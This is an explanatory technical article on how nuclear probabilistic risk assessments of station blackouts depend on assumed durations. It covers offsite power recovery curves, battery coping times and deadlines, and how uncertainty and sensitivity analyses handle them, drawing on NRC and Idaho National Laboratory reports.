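# Sensitivity of probabilistic risk assessment results to assumed recovery times

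## What a risk assessment assumes about time

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also called probabilistic safety assessment, estimates how often a complex system will suffer serious damage, and by what routes. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) lists the three questions an analyst works through: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The method developed around nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants, the Reactor Safety Study. Serious reactor accidents are too rare, and plants too different, for a count of past accidents to give a usable rate for any one plant. A PRA instead builds up the rate from more common events, such as a power line going down or a pump failing to start.

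In many of the accidents that a probabilistic risk assessment models, an essential system stops, a backup with a limited life takes over, and people try to restore the original before the backup runs out. The estimated damage rate then depends on how long the analyst assumes restoration will take and how long the backup will last. The best-documented case is a nuclear plant that loses all its alternating-current (AC) power.

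### From a starting event to a frequency

The results of a PRA are frequencies, meaning average numbers of events per year. Siu and colleagues explain that if a plant loses its grid supply at a frequency of 0.05 a year, the losses occur at irregular intervals that average 20 years.

An assessment begins with an initiating event, which the NRC's introductory page *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* defines as a challenge to plant operation. The analyst then draws an event tree, a diagram that forks wherever a plant system either works or fails. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in either a safe recovery or core damage, the overheating of the reactor fuel. The probability at a fork usually comes from a second diagram, a fault tree, which traces a system's failure back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that would cause it. If a plant has two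 emergency generators and needs only one, for instance, the fault tree must include the ways both could fail, separately or from a common cause.

The frequency of a sequence is a product:

f(sequence) = f(initiating event) × P(first failure, given the event) × P(second failure, given all that came before) × …

Adding up the frequencies of the sequences that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year of operation.

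A branch point in an event tree shows whether power was restored, but not when. Before multiplying along a path, analysts have to convert hours into probabilities, and their assumptions about time enter the assessment at that step.

### One blackout, in order

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fuel is still radioactive, and most of the pumps that carry this heat away run on AC power. If the grid supply fails, which is called a loss of offsite power, the control rods drop, the chain reaction stops, and the emergency diesel generators should start automatically. Typical American plants have two, three or four generators, and one is usually enough. If they all fail, the plant is in station blackout.

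A nuclear plant that has lost all AC power can use only equipment that runs without it. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type in the United States, steam from the steam generators spins a turbine that drives a pump, which sends water back to the steam generators to continue the cooling. The pump's controls often need direct current from the station batteries, which run down within hours because nothing recharges them. The main public analysis of this accident is NRC's *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants*, published in December 2005 and covering all 103 commercial reactors then operating in the United States. In its models, the pump typically fails once the batteries are empty.

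The remaining water then boils away until the fuel is uncovered. The fuel can be uncovered sooner if the seals on the main coolant pumps lose their cooling and leak, because a pressurized water reactor cannot pump replacement water into the reactor itself during a blackout. Meanwhile, people try to restore the grid connection and get at least one diesel running, but they may not succeed in time.

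Baranowsky (1988), in *Evaluation of Station Blackout Accidents at Nuclear Power Plants*, an earlier NRC report, listed among the things to estimate the likelihood that offsite power would return before the systems that cannot run for long without AC power gave out. Written as a formula, with everything else about the blackout held fixed:

P(core damage) = P(T_recovery > T_deadline), where T_deadline = T_backup + T_damage

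T_recovery is the time from the loss of power until its return. T_backup is how long the batteries can support cooling, and T_damage is the further time from loss of cooling to core damage. The non-recovery probability is the probability that T_recovery exceeds the deadline, T_backup + T_damage. George-Williams, Lee and Patelli (2018) explain in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Station Blackouts in Nuclear Power Plants* that battery depletion and the boil-off rate of the coolant together determine the longest acceptable recovery time. When the deadline is a single number, the analyst can read the non-recovery probability off a curve of past outage durations. On the combined curve that NRC used in 2005, 32% of losses of offsite power last longer than 2 hours, 16% longer than 4, and 8% longer than 7.

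A real model compares recovery time with several deadlines, because the deadline depends on what else has failed. The representative event tree in the 2005 study checks for recovery at 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 7 hours, depending on the sequence. George-Williams and colleagues report checks at 1, 2, 4 and 10 hours for the Maanshan plant in Taiwan.

### Four durations behind one probability

Recovery time varies from one outage to the next, so the model represents it as a probability curve. The curve's accuracy depends on the outage data used and on how "recovered" is defined. The definition matters because power may reach the plant's switchyard some time before anyone connects it to the safety equipment.

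Risk assessments usually give backup duration as one round number per plant. That number depends on predicted operator behaviour as well as on the battery. For the Vermont Yankee plant, the NRC listed a battery life of 4 hours, or 8 if operators disconnect some of the loads. Regulation also affects the duration, since a 1988 rule requires every American plant to be able to withstand a blackout for a specified time.

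Analysts use engineering calculations to estimate the time from loss of cooling to damage. The result depends on how fast the coolant leaks or boils and on how the analyst defines damage. Slides from an NRC training course, *Risk-Informed Regulation for Technical Staff*, give one possible criterion, that the water level stay above a third of the height of the core. They also list the time at which a system has to act among the things an analyst must establish for each scenario. The calculated time can change even if the plant does not. For the 2005 study, NRC adopted a new model of seal leakage at Westinghouse reactors. The new leakage rates left more time to restore power in many blackout sequences, which lowered the estimated risk.

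The analyst chooses the mission time, which is the period for which a component must run or for which the model follows the accident. The 2005 models required the diesel generators to run for 24 hours, but in the actual emergencies on record for 1997–2003 the average run was about 8 hours. With NRC's published failure rates, the chance that a given diesel is out for maintenance, fails to start or fails while running is about 0.022 over 8 hours and about 0.035 over 24.

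A single label can hide all four. For example, a model might include an event called "failure to recover offsite power" with a probability of 0.15. On NRC's 2005 curves, that is roughly the chance that an outage caused by a switchyard fault lasts more than 2.5 hours, that one caused by a grid failure lasts more than 4 hours, or that one caused by weather lasts more than 17 hours. Even if a reviewer knows the cause and the deadline, a 4-hour deadline might consist of 3 hours of battery power and 1 hour of boil-off, or the reverse, and a larger battery or a leaking seal would affect the two cases quite differently.

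A less obvious assumption concerns the mission time. In an ordinary event tree, the blackout begins when the grid fails, so a diesel that fails in its twentieth hour is counted as if it had failed at the start, even though the grid might by then have been back for most of a day. George-Williams and colleagues argue that this simplification overstates both the blackout frequency and the non-recovery probability in most cases, because repair of whatever failed first normally begins at once. The NRC made the simplification in 2005 and cited it as one reason for calling its recovery modelling conservative. To interpret the 0.15, a reviewer therefore needs the recovery curve, the deadline and its two parts, and the time from which recovery is measured.

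### The 2005 average, factor by factor

NRC summarized its results for the American fleet as a product of three numbers:

0.0359 × 0.00151 × 0.0552 ≈ 0.0000030, or 3.0E-6

The first factor is the frequency of losses of offsite power per reactor critical year, meaning a year of reactor operation. It is estimated from 24 events in about 724 such years between 1997 and 2004. The second is the probability that the plant's emergency power system then fails. Multiplying the two gives about 5.4E-5 blackouts per reactor critical year, or one in roughly 18,000 years of operation. The third factor is the probability that the plant fails to cope with the blackout, about 1 in 18. Multiplying all three gives 3.0E-6 core damage events per reactor critical year. This was 18% of the average core damage frequency in the study, which covered accidents starting from events such as equipment failures and losses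 of power.

The models computed the damage frequency for each plant, and NRC then divided out the other two factors to get the average coping figure of 0.0552, which was not itself an input. The figure therefore combines the effects of the steam-driven pump, seal leaks, stuck valves, battery life, diesel repair and the return of grid power. It varies by design, from 0.015 for the oldest class of boiling water reactors to 0.096 for Westinghouse plants with three coolant loops.

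Most of the duration assumptions act in this third factor. NRC's breakdown by cause of outage makes that visible:

| Cause of the loss of offsite power | Losses per reactor critical year | Probability that emergency power fails | Probability that coping fails | Blackout core damage frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the plant | 0.00207 | 0.00151 | 0.0216 | 6.8E-8 |
| Switchyard | 0.0104 | 0.00151 | 0.0316 | 5.0E-7 |
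| Grid | 0.0186 | 0.00151 | 0.0566 | 1.6E-6 |
| Weather | 0.00483 | 0.00151 | 0.117 | 8.5E-7 |
| All causes | 0.0359 | 0.00151 | 0.0552 | 3.0E-6 |

The plants and their generators are the same in every row, and so is the second factor. The coping failure probability is more than five times as high for outages caused by weather as for those caused by faults inside the plant, because weather outages last longer. Weather accounts for about 13% of the losses of offsite power but 28% of the blackout damage frequency.

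A toy calculation with NRC's published inputs shows how a deadline works inside the third factor. Give the steam-driven pump a 0.021 probability of failing. If it fails, let the deadline be 1 hour, and if it works, 7 hours. Damage follows when neither the grid nor a repaired diesel arrives in time. Treating the two recoveries as independent, the probability of that is 0.530 × 0.772 = 0.41 for the 1-hour deadline and 0.0795 × 0.332 = 0.026 for the 7-hour one. Weighted by the chances that the pump fails or works, the total is 0.034. Now shorten the longer deadline from 7 hours to 4, as a weaker battery would, and the total becomes 0.083. The damage frequency goes up 2.4 times, though the grid fails exactly as often as before and the diesels are no worse. (The example ignores seal leaks and stuck valves, and it describes no particular plant.)

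Mission time is the main exception. It affects how likely the diesels are to fail while running, so it belongs mostly to the second factor. When NRC reran its models with a mission time of 8 hours instead of 24, most of the change appeared in that factor. The boundary between the second and third factors also depends on time. The 2005 models include a spare gas turbine in the emergency power system if operators can start and connect it within about 30 minutes. A slower one generally counts as a means of recovery, in the third factor.

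### What an uncertainty band leaves fixed

Analysts can check how far to trust a figure like 3.0E-6 in two ways. In an uncertainty analysis, they replace single input values with probability distributions, sample from these many times, and report the spread of the results. In a sensitivity analysis, they change an input or assumption, rerun the model, and see how much the result changes.

An uncertainty analysis and a sensitivity analysis vary different inputs. Let the model's result be g(θ, d), where θ stands for the inputs that have distributions, such as failure rates, and d for a duration that the analyst has set at d₀, say a 4-hour battery life. The uncertainty analysis yields the distribution of g(θ, d₀). Every draw assumes a 4-hour battery, so the distribution doesn't include the effect of a different battery life. A sensitivity analysis of the battery yields g(θ₀, d₁) − g(θ₀, d₀),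 the change in the result when the battery lasts d₁ hours and the other inputs keep their baseline values θ₀, so it leaves out the uncertainty in those inputs.

The published band can be very wide and still leave out uncertainty about battery life. For the blackout core damage frequency across the American fleet, NRC gave a 5th percentile of 9.4E-9 and a 95th percentile of 1.1E-5, more than a thousand times higher. Siu and colleagues define a 95th percentile as the value that the true frequency has a 95% probability of lying below, given what the assessor knows. NRC's band combines differences between plants with uncertainty about parameters, including those of the diesel repair curve, so it reflects some uncertainty about time. However, the study treats each plant's battery life as a set figure, and its event tree checks for recovery at set hours. The band therefore accounts for one plant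 having a 2-hour battery and another an 8-hour one, but not for the possibility that a battery listed at 4 hours dies after 3. It also omits accidents started by earthquakes, fires or floods, the class of event that led to the Fukushima accident of 2011, because the models excluded them.

The recovery curve describes how recovery times vary between events. One outage may last 20 minutes and another two days, and the non-recovery probability already averages over this variation. Uncertainty about the curve itself, such as whether outages in the 1990s are a fair guide to the next one, is separate and needs its own distribution.

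A sensitivity run gives the damage frequency for a 3-hour battery but not the probability that the battery lasts only 3 hours. NRC reported its sensitivity cases as point estimates, with no uncertainty analysis. To include a fixed duration in the uncertainty band, an analyst has to give it a distribution and rerun the uncertainty analysis. If the evidence doesn't support a distribution, the analyst can instead publish a separate band for each plausible duration.

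## Estimating how long offsite power takes to return

Analysts build the recovery curve from records of real outages. When an American nuclear plant loses offsite power, its operator reports the event to the NRC, and Idaho National Laboratory takes the cause and restoration times from those reports. The laboratory's *Loss Of Offsite Power* web page lists the resulting studies, from Baranowsky's 1988 report through the 2005 study to the annual updates. Johnson and Ma (2024), in *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update*, list 189 losses between 1987 and 2023, counting each reactor separately. They also note that the NRC updates its own plant models on a different schedule, so a reviewer should check which edition an assessment uses.

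An analyst turns this list into a non-recovery probability by sorting the outages by cause, deciding what counts as "restored", choosing which years to include and fitting a curve.

### Sorting outages by cause

Johnson and Ma use the same four categories as the 2005 study. A plant-centred loss comes from the plant's own equipment, design or staff. A switchyard-centred loss starts in the switchyard, the area of breakers and transformers where the transmission lines meet the plant. A grid-related loss starts in the transmission network beyond the switchyard, which plant staff do not control. A weather-related loss comes from a storm that can cause disruption well beyond the site. Local damage, such as from a lightning strike on one transformer, counts as plant-centred or switchyard-centred instead.

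Each category has its own curve because the repair work differs. Plant staff can often reset a tripped relay in their own switchyard, but after a grid failure they have to wait for the transmission operator. A hurricane can bring down lines in many places at once and keep repair crews off the roads.

Some events could go in more than one category. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts lost offsite power in a snowstorm on 8 February 2013 and again on 10 February because of ice. Johnson and Ma class the first loss as weather-related and the second as switchyard-centred. The second lasted almost 40 hours, the longest outage in the switchyard category.

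### When power counts as restored

The event list gives up to three times for each outage, all measured from the moment of the loss:

- **Switchyard restoration time:** when usable power was back in the switchyard, or could have been.
- **Potential bus recovery time:** when operators could first have reconnected offsite power to a safety bus, the switchboard that feeds the safety equipment.
- **Actual bus restoration time:** when they did reconnect it.

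Offsite power can be available days before a plant reconnects to it. In April 2011, tornadoes caused all three reactors at Browns Ferry in Alabama to lose offsite power, although one transmission line to the site stayed available throughout. Johnson and Ma record that the switchyard had power after 1 minute, that the reactors could have been reconnected after 16 minutes, and that they were actually reconnected after 7,414 minutes, or just over five days.

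Actual recovery times are longer than potential ones largely because the emergency diesels usually work. While the diesels supply the safety buses, operators have little reason to reconnect quickly to a grid that has just failed, and switching back could cause another interruption. In a station blackout, the diesels are not supplying power, so operators would reconnect as soon as they could. Johnson and Ma therefore fit their curves to the potential time.

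The potential time also has a weakness, because it often rests on engineering judgement. A blackout in the north-eastern United States cut off nine reactors on 14 August 2003, and the list puts the potential time for each exactly 5 minutes after the switchyard time. That may be a sensible allowance, but nobody measured it, and a crew in a real blackout might need longer.

The actual time is usually recorded, and it gives an upper limit on the potential time. The switchyard time suits an assessment that models the operators' reconnection work as a separate step. Without that step, the switchyard time underestimates the recovery time.

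The comparison below applies the three definitions to the 17 grid-related losses that Johnson and Ma used for their grid curve. When one outage affected several reactors at a site, it uses the longest recovery time among them.

| Definition of "restored" | Median | Losses longer than 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Power in the switchyard | 97 minutes | 2 |
| Safety bus could have been reconnected | 103 minutes | 2 |
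| Safety bus was reconnected | 220 minutes | 5 |

Fitting the curve to actual recovery times instead of potential ones raises the estimated chance that a grid outage lasts more than 4 hours from 0.22 to 0.49.

### Fitting the curve

Most outages end within a few hours and a few go on for days. Analysts usually describe such data with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. The non-recovery probability at time t is then

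P(T > t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The parameter μ is the mean of the logged durations, and e^μ is the median outage. The parameter σ is their standard deviation, and it sets how far outages spread around the median. Because the scale is logarithmic, the spread works by multiplication: about two-thirds of outages should last between the median divided by e^σ and the median multiplied by e^σ.

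The fitting can be done in a spreadsheet. For grid-related losses, the natural logarithms of the 17 potential times, in hours, have an average of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.36, which gives a median of 1.42 hours. For a 4-hour deadline, (ln 4 − 0.35) / 1.36 = 0.76, so the chance of exceeding the deadline is 0.22.

Johnson and Ma report these results for 1997–2023, with standard errors in brackets:

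| Category | Outages | μ | σ | Median (hours) | Mean (hours) | P(T > 4 hours) | P(T > 24 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant-centred | 16 | 0.53 (0.55) | 2.19 (0.39) | 1.69 | 18.6 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Switchyard-centred | 32 | 0.33 (0.30) | 1.69 (0.21) | 1.39 | 5.8 | 0.27 | 0.046 |
| Grid-related | 17 | 0.35 (0.33) | 1.36 (0.23) | 1.42 | 3.6 | 0.22 | 0.019 |
| Weather-related | 20 | 1.83 (0.44) | 1.99 (0.31) | 6.20 | 44.5 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

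The median alone is a poor guide to risk. Plant-centred and grid-related outages have similar medians, but plant-centred ones are about six times as likely to last more than a day because their σ is larger.

The standard errors are σ/√n for μ and σ/√(2(n − 1)) for σ, where n is the number of outages. If the errors in μ and σ are independent, the 90% range for the grid curve's value of 0.22 is about 0.11 to 0.38.

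### Rarer but longer

The NRC found in 2005 that losses of offsite power had become less frequent since the 1980s but lasted longer on average in 1997–2004 than in 1986–1996. Both changes have continued. The average frequency for reactors at power has fallen from 0.0359 a year in the 2005 study to 0.0236 in 2009–2023, and no American reactor lost offsite power in 2022 or 2023.

Outage durations, by contrast, have increased. Johnson and Ma's trend line for all outages since 1997 shows the typical duration rising from about 1 hour that year to 6.4 hours in 2023, a statistically significant increase. Among the four categories, only switchyard-centred losses have a significant trend of their own. Weather also accounted for a larger share of losses in 2009–2023 (33%) than in 1987–2008 (16%), which would lengthen the average outage even if every category's curve had stayed the same.

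Many assessments need a single curve covering all causes. The analyst gets this composite curve by weighting each category's curve by its share of the total frequency:

P(T > t) = Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(T > t), where wᵢ = fᵢ / Σ f

Here fᵢ is the frequency of losses in category i. The table compares the composite curve from 2005 with one built from Johnson and Ma's four curves and their frequencies for reactors at power. Multiplying each probability by the total frequency gives the expected number of outages of that length per reactor critical year.

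| Outage longer than | Probability, 2005 study | Probability, 2023 update | Outages a year, 2005 study | Outages a year, 2023 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| 2 hours | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| 4 hours | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.0057 | 0.0091 |
| 7 hours | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.0029 | 0.0066 |

Outages longer than an hour have become rarer, but those longer than 7 hours have become more than twice as frequent. The fall in total losses is therefore misleading for a plant with a long deadline for restoring power. An assessment that takes the frequency of losses from the new update but keeps the 2005 recovery curve would include this fall without accounting for the increase in long outages.

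The chance of exceeding 4 hours increased from 0.16 to 0.37. With the new curves but the 2005 mix of causes, it would be 0.29, so longer outages within the categories explain somewhat more than half of the increase, and the new mix explains the rest.

A national composite can also be wrong for a particular plant. If storms cause nearly all of a plant's losses of offsite power, the chance that a loss lasts more than 4 hours is closer to the weather curve's 0.59 than to the composite's 0.37.

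### Choices that move the curve

Johnson and Ma estimate outage frequencies from 2009–2023 data because they consider that period most representative of current plants. The durations of outages in those years did not fit a lognormal distribution, so for durations they used a larger set that did, starting in 1997, when electricity deregulation began. They left out older outages because durations have been rising, and including the older ones would underestimate recovery times.

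That argument also counts against the years from 1997 to 2008. Fourteen of the 49 outages in those years lasted more than 4 hours, based on the potential times in the event list, compared with 18 of the 36 since. The change is largest for switchyard-centred losses, which went from 2 of 20 to 7 of 12. The fitted curve gives a probability of 0.27 for that category, which matches neither period well. An analyst who believes the recent record is the better guide could keep the shorter window and use a different distribution, or take the probability directly from the counts. The sample would be smaller, with only five grid-related outages since 2009.

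The curves also combine outages at running reactors with outages at reactors that were already shut down. Johnson and Ma follow the 2005 study in doing this to get more data, and a storm damages the same lines whether or not the reactor is running. But since 1997, 13 of the 47 outages at running reactors lasted more than 4 hours, compared with 19 of the 38 at shut-down reactors. During a shutdown, staff may have taken spare lines and transformers out of service for maintenance, and restoring power is usually less urgent. The longest plant-centred outage, six days at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2013, happened during a shutdown.

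Removing the shutdown events would introduce a different bias. Operators sometimes shut reactors down before a hurricane arrives. They did so at Turkey Point in Florida in 1992, and the plant then went without offsite power for five and a half days. Outages like that belong in the weather curve even though the reactors weren't running when the power failed. An analyst can keep the weather events and drop the maintenance-related ones, provided they state this in the assessment.

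Analysts can hardly avoid pooling data across plants. At the recent frequency, a reactor at power loses offsite power about once in 43 years, so no plant has enough outages to estimate its own recovery curve. A few places are still overrepresented in the pooled data. Pilgrim, which closed in 2019, accounts for 4 of the 20 weather-related outages. All seven grid-related losses at running reactors since 2009 occurred in two of the grid reliability organisation's six North American regions. Reactors in the south-east had none in more than 600 years of combined operation.

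A single event can also dominate a category. The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected nine reactors at seven sites, and Johnson and Ma count it as seven of their 17 grid-related outages. Potential recovery times that day ranged from 54 minutes at Ginna to 11 hours at Davis-Besse. Without those seven outages, the chance of a grid outage exceeding 4 hours falls from 0.22 to 0.17. One failure caused all seven, so they carry less information than seven independent outages would, and the standard errors in the table above are too small.

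The same day had an even larger effect on the frequency in the 2005 study, because 8 of the 13 grid-related losses at running reactors happened then. That day has since dropped out of the 15-year window, which is one reason the estimated frequency of grid-related losses has fallen from 0.0186 to 0.0055 a year.

### Spotting a poor fit

The simplest check is to count. For several durations, compare the share of recorded outages that lasted longer with the probability on the fitted curve. The weather category comes out like this:

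| Longer than | Recorded outages (of 20) | Recorded share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 4 hours | 14 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 10 hours | 11 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 16 hours | 8 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 24 hours | 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 48 hours | 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The curve is too low between 4 and 16 hours and too high after a day. With 20 outages, a recorded share has a standard error of about 0.1, so any single gap is weak evidence of a poor fit. But the fitted distribution also has a mean of 44.5 hours and a median of 6.2 hours, compared with 17 and 13 hours for the recorded outages.

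Three very short entries cause much of the misfit: Browns Ferry in 2011 and Seabrook in 2001, at 16 minutes each, and Pilgrim in 2015, at 2 minutes. The actual reconnections took between 35 hours and five days. On a logarithmic scale, 2 minutes is far below the other values, so it lowers the median and increases σ, which stretches the curve in both directions. A reviewer who finds a misfit like this should check the event reports to see whether operators could have reconnected that quickly with the diesels out of action.

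Leaving out one event at a time also shows how much the curves depend on single events. Without the Arkansas outage, the mean of the plant-centred curve drops from 18.6 hours to 7.7. The shortest entry in the grid-related curve is a loss at Pilgrim in October 2013, with a potential recovery time of 2 minutes and an actual one of 23 hours. Removing it barely changes the chance of exceeding 4 hours, from 0.22 to 0.21, but reduces the chance of exceeding 24 hours from 0.019 to 0.004. The longest grid-related entry is 11 hours, so the curve's estimate for outages of more than a day depends heavily on an analyst's judgement that power at Pilgrim could have been restored in 2 minutes.

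## How long backups last and how that deadline enters the calculation

To calculate the probability of core damage from the recovery curve, an analyst must also decide how long the plant has to restore power, and whether to measure that time from when the grid fails or from when the last generator fails.

### What sets the deadline

An empty battery is not the only thing that can stop the steam-driven pump in a pressurized water reactor, although Baranowsky thought the batteries were perhaps the most important limit. The pump draws from a storage tank that can run dry. Some steam valves work on compressed air, and their local reservoirs hold enough for only a limited number of operations. Without ventilation, the rooms that house the equipment heat up. The backup lasts until the first of these limits:

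T_backup = min(T_battery, T_water, T_air, T_heat)

A larger battery therefore helps only until the next limit is reached. Operators can delay most of these limits by opening doors to let heat out, connecting bottles of compressed air, working valves by hand and finding other sources of water. They can also make the battery last longer by load shedding, which means switching off equipment that isn't needed for cooling.

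The time from loss of cooling to core damage varies with the reactor's design and with when the pump stops. If the pump never starts, Baranowsky's report estimates that the fuel is uncovered after about 45 minutes in Babcock & Wilcox reactors, whose steam generators hold little water, and after about 1.6 hours in Westinghouse reactors. If the pump runs for several hours, the fuel has cooled by the time it stops, so the water lasts longer. In Baranowsky's example of such an accident, the pump stops after about 6 hours and the fuel is uncovered after about 9.

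More recent simulations from Idaho National Laboratory show how much the conditions matter. *Plant-Level Scenario-Based Risk Analysis for Enhanced Resilient PWR* (Ma, Parisi and colleagues, 2018) models blackouts in which AC power never returns, to test whether new fuel cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, would give operators more time. It compares the standard zirconium alloy tube with one made of an iron, chromium and aluminium alloy (FeCrAl) and with a standard tube coated in chromium.

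| Simulated blackout | Core damage with standard cladding | Gain with FeCrAl | Gain with chromium coating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-hour battery, small seal leak (21 gallons a minute per pump) | 10 h 32 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| 8-hour battery, small seal leak | 15 h 40 min | 1 h 9 min | 15 min |
| 4-hour battery, leak of 182 gallons a minute per pump | 10 h 22 min | 21 min | 8 min |
| The same leak, but operators do not lower the pressure | 7 h 10 min | 16 min | 9 min |
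| 4-hour battery, leak of 480 gallons a minute per pump | 5 h 25 min | 21 min | 4 min |
| Steam-driven pump never runs | 2 h 35 min | 6 min | 3 min |

The new cladding gained little time because it can lengthen only the period between the water level starting to fall in the reactor vessel and the cladding reaching its melting point. In the first row, that period lasts an hour and starts at 9 hours 30 minutes. The one large gain, with FeCrAl and an 8-hour battery, occurred because an overheated pipe burst in the simulation. The pressure dropped, so the emergency tanks could push their remaining water into the reactor.

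Ma and colleagues estimated that FeCrAl would reduce the core damage frequency of these sequences by about 4%, and the chromium coating by about 2%. They cautioned that core damage frequency does not account for another benefit of the new claddings, which produced far less hydrogen.

Doubling the battery life, by contrast, delayed core damage by more than 5 hours. The delay is longer than the 4 hours of added battery life because the fuel gives off less heat by the time the larger battery runs out. In the case with the 182-gallon leak, operators also gained more than 3 hours by lowering reactor pressure, which slows the leak and lets the emergency tanks empty into the reactor. With the largest leak, the reactor loses water so fast that a bigger battery would probably delay core damage only slightly.

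These simulated times can differ a lot from the deadline in the risk model. In the first row, the fuel survives for six and a half hours after the battery dies, but the risk model in the same study counts the sequence as core damage if AC power isn't back within 4 hours and operators can't keep the pump running without the battery. This assumption is cautious but not arbitrary, because operators would also have lost the instruments and controls they need to restore cooling. The choice of deadline has a large effect on the result. In the probabilities that Ma and colleagues list, the chance that neither the grid nor a diesel has returned falls from 0.086 at 4 hours to 0.014 at 9 hours.

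### The blackout rule

The battery life in a risk assessment often comes from a regulatory analysis. The 1988 blackout rule, *Loss of all alternating current power* in the Code of Federal Regulations, doesn't set the number of hours for which a plant must withstand a blackout, usually called the coping duration. It lists four factors on which each plant must base its own figure:

- how many emergency power sources the plant has beyond the minimum it needs
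- how reliable they are
- how often the plant is likely to lose offsite power
- how long offsite power will probably take to return

The plant's operator must then show by analysis that the batteries and other support systems can keep the core cool for that long. The operator can skip this analysis if tests show that a separate AC source, such as an extra generator, can power the shutdown equipment within 10 minutes.

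Baranowsky's report, part of the technical basis for the rule, identified what a plant would need to keep the frequency of core melt from blackouts at or below about one per 100,000 reactor-years. The plant would have to cope with a blackout for 2 to 4 hours, and perhaps 8. Its diesels would also have to start at least 95% of the time and be unlikely to fail together.

A coping duration is therefore a requirement that a plant has shown it can meet, not a forecast of when the battery will run out. An assessor who uses it as a forecast may greatly underestimate or overestimate how long the battery will last. A battery in good condition could last much longer than 4 hours, but it could also run out sooner if operators shed loads later than the analysis assumes.

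A plant's coping duration can also go out of date, and under NRC's review guidance, plants are expected to re-evaluate it if the underlying assumptions change. One of the four factors is the probable time to restore offsite power, and outages have lengthened since 1988. According to NRC, the rule was also based on the assumption that only one reactor at a multi-reactor site would be in blackout. At Fukushima in 2011, several reactors lost AC power together.

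### Battery tests after Fukushima

After Fukushima, the NRC paid Brookhaven National Laboratory to find out how long plant batteries could last if AC power stayed off. The NRC's 2015 report, *Testing to Evaluate Extended Battery Operation in Nuclear Power Plants*, describes tests on three battery models that American plants use.

In the first set of tests, the laboratory drained each battery at a constant current. The largest could supply 290 amps for 8 hours or 42 amps for 72 hours. A battery gives up more of its charge when it drains slowly, so cutting the load to a seventh made the battery last nine times as long.

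The second set followed load-shedding plans from four real plants. In the 12 tests, the batteries lasted between 22 and 48 hours. The longest battery life any plant had claimed to meet the blackout rule was 8 hours. A formula that the laboratory fitted to its earlier tests predicted every result to within 3 hours. Engineers can therefore calculate the life of a battery in known condition well once they know the loads. They are less sure which loads operators will switch off, and when. Plant operators told NRC that longer battery life typically depends on timely load shedding.

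Several differences between the laboratory and a plant would shorten these times. The batteries had been through many deep discharges but were not near the end of their lives, and the room stayed at a steady temperature. Each test ended when the average voltage per cell fell to 1.75 volts, but equipment at the end of a long cable may need more. Operators might also get little warning, because the voltage falls slowly for most of the discharge and then quickly once it is below about 1.85 volts. After a very long discharge, the acid becomes so weak that a battery left in that state for several hours may not recharge even when AC power returns.

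The tests are good evidence that the assumed battery life of 4 hours is often too short, but they don't justify assuming 24 hours for every plant. An analyst using a figure like that has to show that the plant's own procedure sheds the loads in time, that the water and air supplies would last as long as the battery, and that room temperatures would stay acceptable for that long.

### From battery life to non-recovery probability

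In *Considering Variability in Battery Depletion Time for Conditional Core Damage Probability Calculation*, Lee and Kim (2025) use a recovery curve for switchyard-centred outages from the 2020 edition of Idaho's study. The curve is lognormal with μ = 0.44 and σ = 1.66, which gives a median outage of about 1.6 hours. They allow 1 hour from loss of cooling to core damage, so with a 4-hour battery the deadline for restoring power is 5 hours. The probability that power is still off at that point is 0.24.

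The table repeats this for other batteries. The last column uses the 2023 weather curve instead (μ = 1.83, σ = 1.99).

| Battery life | Deadline | Non-recovery probability, switchyard curve | Non-recovery probability, weather curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3 hours | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 4 hours | 5 hours | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 8 hours | 9 hours | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 24 hours | 25 hours | 0.05 | 0.24 |

On the switchyard curve, each step down the table lowers the probability by about 0.10, but the first step takes 2 extra hours of battery, the second 4 and the third 16. Each extra hour helps less because the easy repairs are finished first. Of the outages still going after 3 hours, 18% end within the next hour, compared with only 5% of those still going after 25 hours. The longest battery is still worth having, since going from 8 hours to 24 cuts the remaining probability by two-thirds.

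Doubling battery life from 4 hours to 8 lowers the non-recovery probability by 40% for switchyard outages but by only 22% for weather-related ones.

The deadline depends just as much on how long the fuel survives after the battery dies. If that is 6.5 hours, as in the Idaho simulation with a small leak, the deadline for a 4-hour battery is 10.5 hours. The switchyard probability is then 0.12, half the figure in the table. An assessor could gain more by replacing a generic 1-hour allowance with a simulation of the plant than by doing a great deal of work on the battery.

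### Averaging over an uncertain battery life

If the battery's life is uncertain but 4 hours is a reasonable average, entering 4 hours in the formula underestimates the risk.

If a battery is equally likely to last 2 hours or 6, the non-recovery probabilities are 0.346 and 0.182, which average 0.264. A battery that always lasts 4 hours, the mean of the two, gives only 0.241. The average is higher because the non-recovery curve flattens as the deadline lengthens, so losing 2 hours adds more risk than gaining 2 hours removes. If the battery is equally likely to last 1 hour or 7, the average rises to 0.30.

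Mathematicians call a curve of this shape convex, and the general result is Jensen's inequality. For an uncertain deadline D that is independent of the outage,

E[P(T > D)] ≥ P(T > E[D])

where E means the average over the possible values of D. A lognormal recovery curve is convex at all times later than e^(μ − σ²), which is about 6 minutes here, so the inequality holds for any realistic deadline. An analyst should therefore compute the non-recovery probability for each plausible battery life first, and average the results afterwards.

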